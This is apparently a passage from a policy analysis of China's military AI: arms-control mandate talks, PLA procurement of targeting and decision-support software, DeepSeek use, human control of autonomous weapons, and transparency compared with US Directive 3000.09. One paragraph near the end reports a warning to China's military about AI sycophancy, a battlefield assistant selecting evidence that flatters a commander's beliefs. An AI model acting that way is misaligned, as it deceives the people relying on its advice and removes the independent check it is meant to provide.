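| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

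The mandate requires the experts to write the instrument itself, whereas the previous one had them draft only its "elements". They will set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, consider measures to help states comply, and examine whether the law needs further development. Their report must also recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

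Neither Løvold nor 日本時事新聞 reports what China said at the conference about a binding treaty. Løvold names Russia and the United States as the countries that weakened the mandate, and the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as these two. Much of the final drafting took place in private. China may have supported the word "negotiate", opposed it quietly or said nothing.

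The consensus shows only that China was willing to accept the final wording. Because Russia refused even to "negotiate", China did not have to reveal whether it would have accepted Schialer's protocol.

The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and from 30 August to 3 September. They must decide by consensus which legal form to recommend in 2028.

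## Does China's military practice match its stated limits?

According to Geopolitechs, Li Chijiang stated four limits at A Coruña: human control of weapons, no pursuit of absolute military advantage, no AI arms race, and transparency about policy. Outsiders can only partly check these statements, because most public information about China's military AI comes from rival governments or from companies promoting their products. Both may exaggerate China's capabilities, since American officials have a reason to make its forces look dangerous and Chinese manufacturers want to sell their drones.

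### Intelligentization and the five-year plans

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a three-stage process, according to *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Mechanization means adding advanced machinery, informatization means connecting it through networks and data, and intelligentization means using AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions. A mechanized navy has ships with missiles. In an informatized navy, a satellite can send those ships a target's position. In an intelligentized navy, software might pick out the enemy vessel from thousands of images and suggest which ship should fire. The PLA is working on the last two stages at the same time.

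The PLA is interested in speed because its doctrine is to paralyse an opponent by striking the points that hold the opponent's forces together, such as sensors, communications and command posts. It wants AI to help find those points. This approach favours commanders who decide quickly, though it doesn't rule out human control.

China's five-year plans openly call for military AI. The draft plan for 2021–2025 called for faster development of "intelligent weapons and equipment", according to the defence publisher Janes. The legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, in March 2026, a month after the A Coruña summit. In EUCLERA's English translation, the government promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to develop "an intelligent military system". Tang notes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that no earlier plan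 under Xi Jinping had referred to unmanned and intelligent warfare. The emphasis seems to have moved from individual weapons to whole forces built around them.

The plan's defence chapters call for better rules and stricter enforcement in the armed forces, but do not mention human control of weapons. The omission is weak evidence, since the chapters are only a few pages long.

Plans are also better evidence of a government's goals than of its capabilities. Tang points out that Beijing has tried for years to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, a policy called military-civil fusion, and that the new plan's "green channels" for civilian companies suggest obstacles remain. The PLA's own newspaper complained in 2019 that progress was slow or had stalled in some regions.

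### What the PLA has tried to buy

The most detailed evidence on Chinese programmes comes from procurement notices. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set using keywords and a language model, translated them with a model, and read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

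The PLA asked for software to detect submarines, track satellites, translate foreign documents and produce deepfakes. Many budgets were small and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, so the researchers think many of the requests were for trials and prototypes.

Some of the requests concern decisions that China says people should make. The PLA wanted systems that predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, and others that help commanders allocate resources and set military objectives. It also wanted help with targeting, which the American armed forces divide into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests covered the first three steps, so the PLA was mainly asking for software that finds and tracks targets for officers.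 The requests don't specify who decides whether to attack.

Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, had no access to classified documents, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study. Their sample therefore covers the weapons that most directly raise the question of human control least. A request also doesn't show that anyone built the product. Readers cannot check the researchers' interpretation, because the documents are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually.

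Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because they show that the PLA at least chose a supplier. A separate CSET study identified 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won more than one. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The traditional arms industry still seems to lead, although private technology companies get much of the attention.

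### DeepSeek and other commercial models

Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 story carried by The Jerusalem Post. A dozen PLA tenders from 2025 indicated use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and one referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle, the P60, which it said could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the university's claim or establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

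Even if the university's figures are right, they don't mean the system gives good advice. A commander could not review 10,000 scenarios in the time such a system saves, and would have to trust the software to choose which ones to show.

Reports from 2026 suggest the PLA's interest has widened. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives described procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. They also said the PLA had used such models in cyber exercises and explored them for routine work such as writing medical records (*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*, 2026). The committees had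 an interest in the finding because they were campaigning to keep Chinese models out of American government contracts.

The Pentagon described similar uses in its annual report to Congress, writing that language models could help China with cyber operations, military decisions and influence campaigns, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). The same month, the Pentagon had opened a platform that offers commercial models to its own staff. The PLA's use of DeepSeek therefore does not distinguish it from the US military, and it breaks none of Li's promises.

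### Are the weapons under human control?

China's military parade in September 2025 featured unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Spectators could learn little about human control from the parade, because an aircraft that waits for a pilot's order before firing looks the same as one that chooses its own targets.

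Patents and tenders are a little more informative. Reuters found two dozen that aimed to let drones recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. In one patent filing, Beihang University described using DeepSeek to help a swarm decide how to deal with small drones and light aircraft. Many governments would probably accept autonomy in that kind of defence, for much the same reason they accept guns that automatically shoot down missiles.

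The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) covers several unmanned systems that Chinese companies advertised as using AI to navigate and coordinate. These systems "generally still require human operators" to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, exhibitors displayed a model of a two-seat fighter that could direct drones, as well as equipment for launching swarms. The department judged the advertised AI features to be either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. This judgement deserves some weight because the department's officials would normally gain from stressing Chinese progress. But it mostly covers 2024 and advertised products, and the PLA may never display its most advanced systems at an air show.

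None of these programmes contradicts China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons, because the ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics China lists. Critics who treat the drones as proof of hypocrisy are holding China to a broader ban than it proposed.

China's general promise to keep all relevant weapons under human control is more demanding, and outsiders cannot check it. In one request, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If four operators used it to direct 80 armed drones, 20 each, and every drone reported a target within the same minute, each operator would have three seconds per target. Whether this counted as human control would depend on the operators' orders, what the drones did if nobody answered, and whether they stopped attacking when they lost contact. The PLA publishes none of this information,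 but its secrecy does not show that China breaks the promise.

The same time pressure applies to nuclear weapons, even though China has accepted human control over the decision to use them. The Department of War believes that China is developing the ability to launch its missiles before an incoming strike lands. China's satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The department doesn't claim that AI makes any decision in this process. Still, a leader with so little time would risk launching in response to a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983.

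Exports are a separate problem because China's promises about its weapons do not bind foreign buyers. Chinese companies have sold armed drones abroad for years, mostly models that a crew flies remotely. The Department of War says that China has continued to export microelectronics and small jet engines that Russia uses in military drones, but that it has not given Russia lethal aid for the war in Ukraine. Russian engineers who put Chinese chips into drones decide how much autonomy those drones have. Under China's own principles, states should keep military AI out of dangerous hands, but the principles do not specify whether this covers components.

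### Distrust of officers and distrust of machines

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA lacks trust in its officers' ability to make decisions and sees AI as a way to compensate. This is one reason it wants software that advises commanders. It also makes the promise of human control harder to keep in practice, because the officers in charge of the software are the ones whose judgment the PLA doubts. If an officer overrules a recommendation and the attack fails, he will have to explain himself to superiors who already doubted him, so accepting the recommendation is safer for his career.

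Chinese military writers disagree on how far to trust AI. In earlier research, Kania described some who expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human thought. On that view, human control of individual decisions would eventually become a handicap. The government took the opposite position in its 2025 white paper.

Others worry about whether the technology works. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) cites an earlier review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, which contrasts the leadership's confidence in AI with the views of Chinese defence experts, who described technical problems that could keep the PLA from benefiting. Yang links to a South China Morning Post article, published by July 2026, about a warning to China's military that covered AI sycophancy on the battlefield,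 meaning a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a commander already believed that an enemy ship was preparing to attack, a sycophantic assistant might select the evidence that supported him. He would still be formally in control but would lose the independent check that the assistant was supposed to provide.

These worries are mostly about losing battles, but they give the PLA its own reasons to keep people involved. They also make China's support for human control more believable than if only diplomats had expressed it. Kania's point about the PLA's centralised command supports the same conclusion. But an army can want reliable machines and obedient officers without caring much about civilians, so these reasons do not guarantee the control that humanitarian law requires.

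### Absolute advantage and the arms race

China's promise not to seek absolute advantage is difficult to test while China is behind. Many of the PLA's requests concerned ways to find American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites, according to Probasco and colleagues. A country would want these abilities whether it hoped to defend itself against a stronger navy or to overtake it. Chinese researchers still depend partly on American technology. Among patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a group of universities with a history of defence research, Reuters found 35 that cited Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that cited Huawei's alternative. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the defence university, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

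The Department of War says that the PLA's goals for 2027 are a "strategic counterbalance" against the United States and a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan. If that is right, China wants parity with the United States but clear superiority over Taiwan, and its principle, as written, makes no exception for weak opponents. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is part of China and that the principle concerns relations between states, but this would do little to reassure Taiwan's government.

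The promise to avoid an arms race is even harder to break, because almost any purchase can count as meeting a country's own needs. Li said that China would pursue intelligentization in line with "global trends in military transformation" and its own security requirements. But keeping up with other armed forces is close to what most people mean by an arms race. The United States reasons similarly. Its officials described a plan to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025 as an answer to China's greater numbers.

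CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports an American consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does. This makes it harder to present China as a reluctant follower. But the estimate covers equipment in general, and nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for China's spending on military AI, so spending figures do not establish whether China's practice matches its stated limits.

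### Principles without published rules

Li promised transparency about policy, and China does publish its principles. It does not seem to have published a directive to its forces on what human control requires, a procedure for the legal review of autonomous weapons, or a standard for testing them. Classified versions may exist, since a large army could hardly field such systems without some internal rules. But the PLA does make some of its regulations public. Tang mentions new ones in 2026, reported by state media, on research into military theory and on the supervision of fuel supplies.

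The United States publishes much more. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. The revised version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal review, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

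The contrast is limited. The American directive does not require a person to approve each strike, the word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly, and a senior official can waive the approval process in urgent cases. The results of individual reviews are normally not public, so outsiders can't verify American compliance either. But a member of Congress or a journalist can ask whether the officials named in the directive approved a particular weapon, while nobody can ask the PLA an equally specific question. The A Coruña Declaration's recommendations on sharing policies and review methods were meant to narrow this sort of gap.

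China is also only partly open about its military spending. Its announced defence budget for 2024 was about $231 billion, while the Department of War estimates that it spent between $304 billion and $377 billion. The estimate comes from a rival, but the department says academics and industry experts broadly agree that the announced budget is incomplete.

The procurement notices are an exception. Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how specific the PLA was about sensitive subjects such as space operations and cyberattacks. The PLA probably wanted bids from companies outside the traditional arms industry, which needed to know what to offer. As a side effect, other governments learned something about Chinese plans.

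### The Defence Ministry's criticism of the United States

On 11 March 2026, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin criticised unrestricted military use of AI in response to a question about American operations against Venezuela and Iran and American pressure on technology companies. He said such practices erode ethical restraints and accountability in war and could lead to a loss of control over the technology, according to Xinhua. He also warned that the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* could become real.

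The English version of his answer makes a firmer commitment to human control than the Chinese version. In the ministry's bilingual text, the English says that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", while the Chinese says only that people should take the lead in military uses of AI. The translator may simply have added a familiar phrase, which China has used in Chinese elsewhere.

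Jiang did not apply his criticism to China's own forces. He objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", yet the PLA had asked for software to help set military objectives. The two may be consistent if officers can question the software's advice and often reject it, but Jiang did not explain where the limit lies or how the PLA stays within it. For its 2025 review, Reuters asked the ministry about China's military use of AI and got no response.

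His complaint about unrestricted use also raises the question of whether Chinese companies can restrict how the military uses their AI. The American dispute became public because companies could object to what the Pentagon wanted. The Department of War says that China uses military-civil fusion to ensure that its commercial AI sector continuously supports the PLA. The department is describing a rival, but Chinese officials do not seem to have said publicly what limits a company such as DeepSeek could place on military use of its models.

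Jiang's criticism of American conduct may be justified whatever China does. The United States has used these systems in recent wars, so outsiders have a record to examine. The PLA has not fought in decades, and nobody outside it knows how closely its officers would supervise their software in combat.
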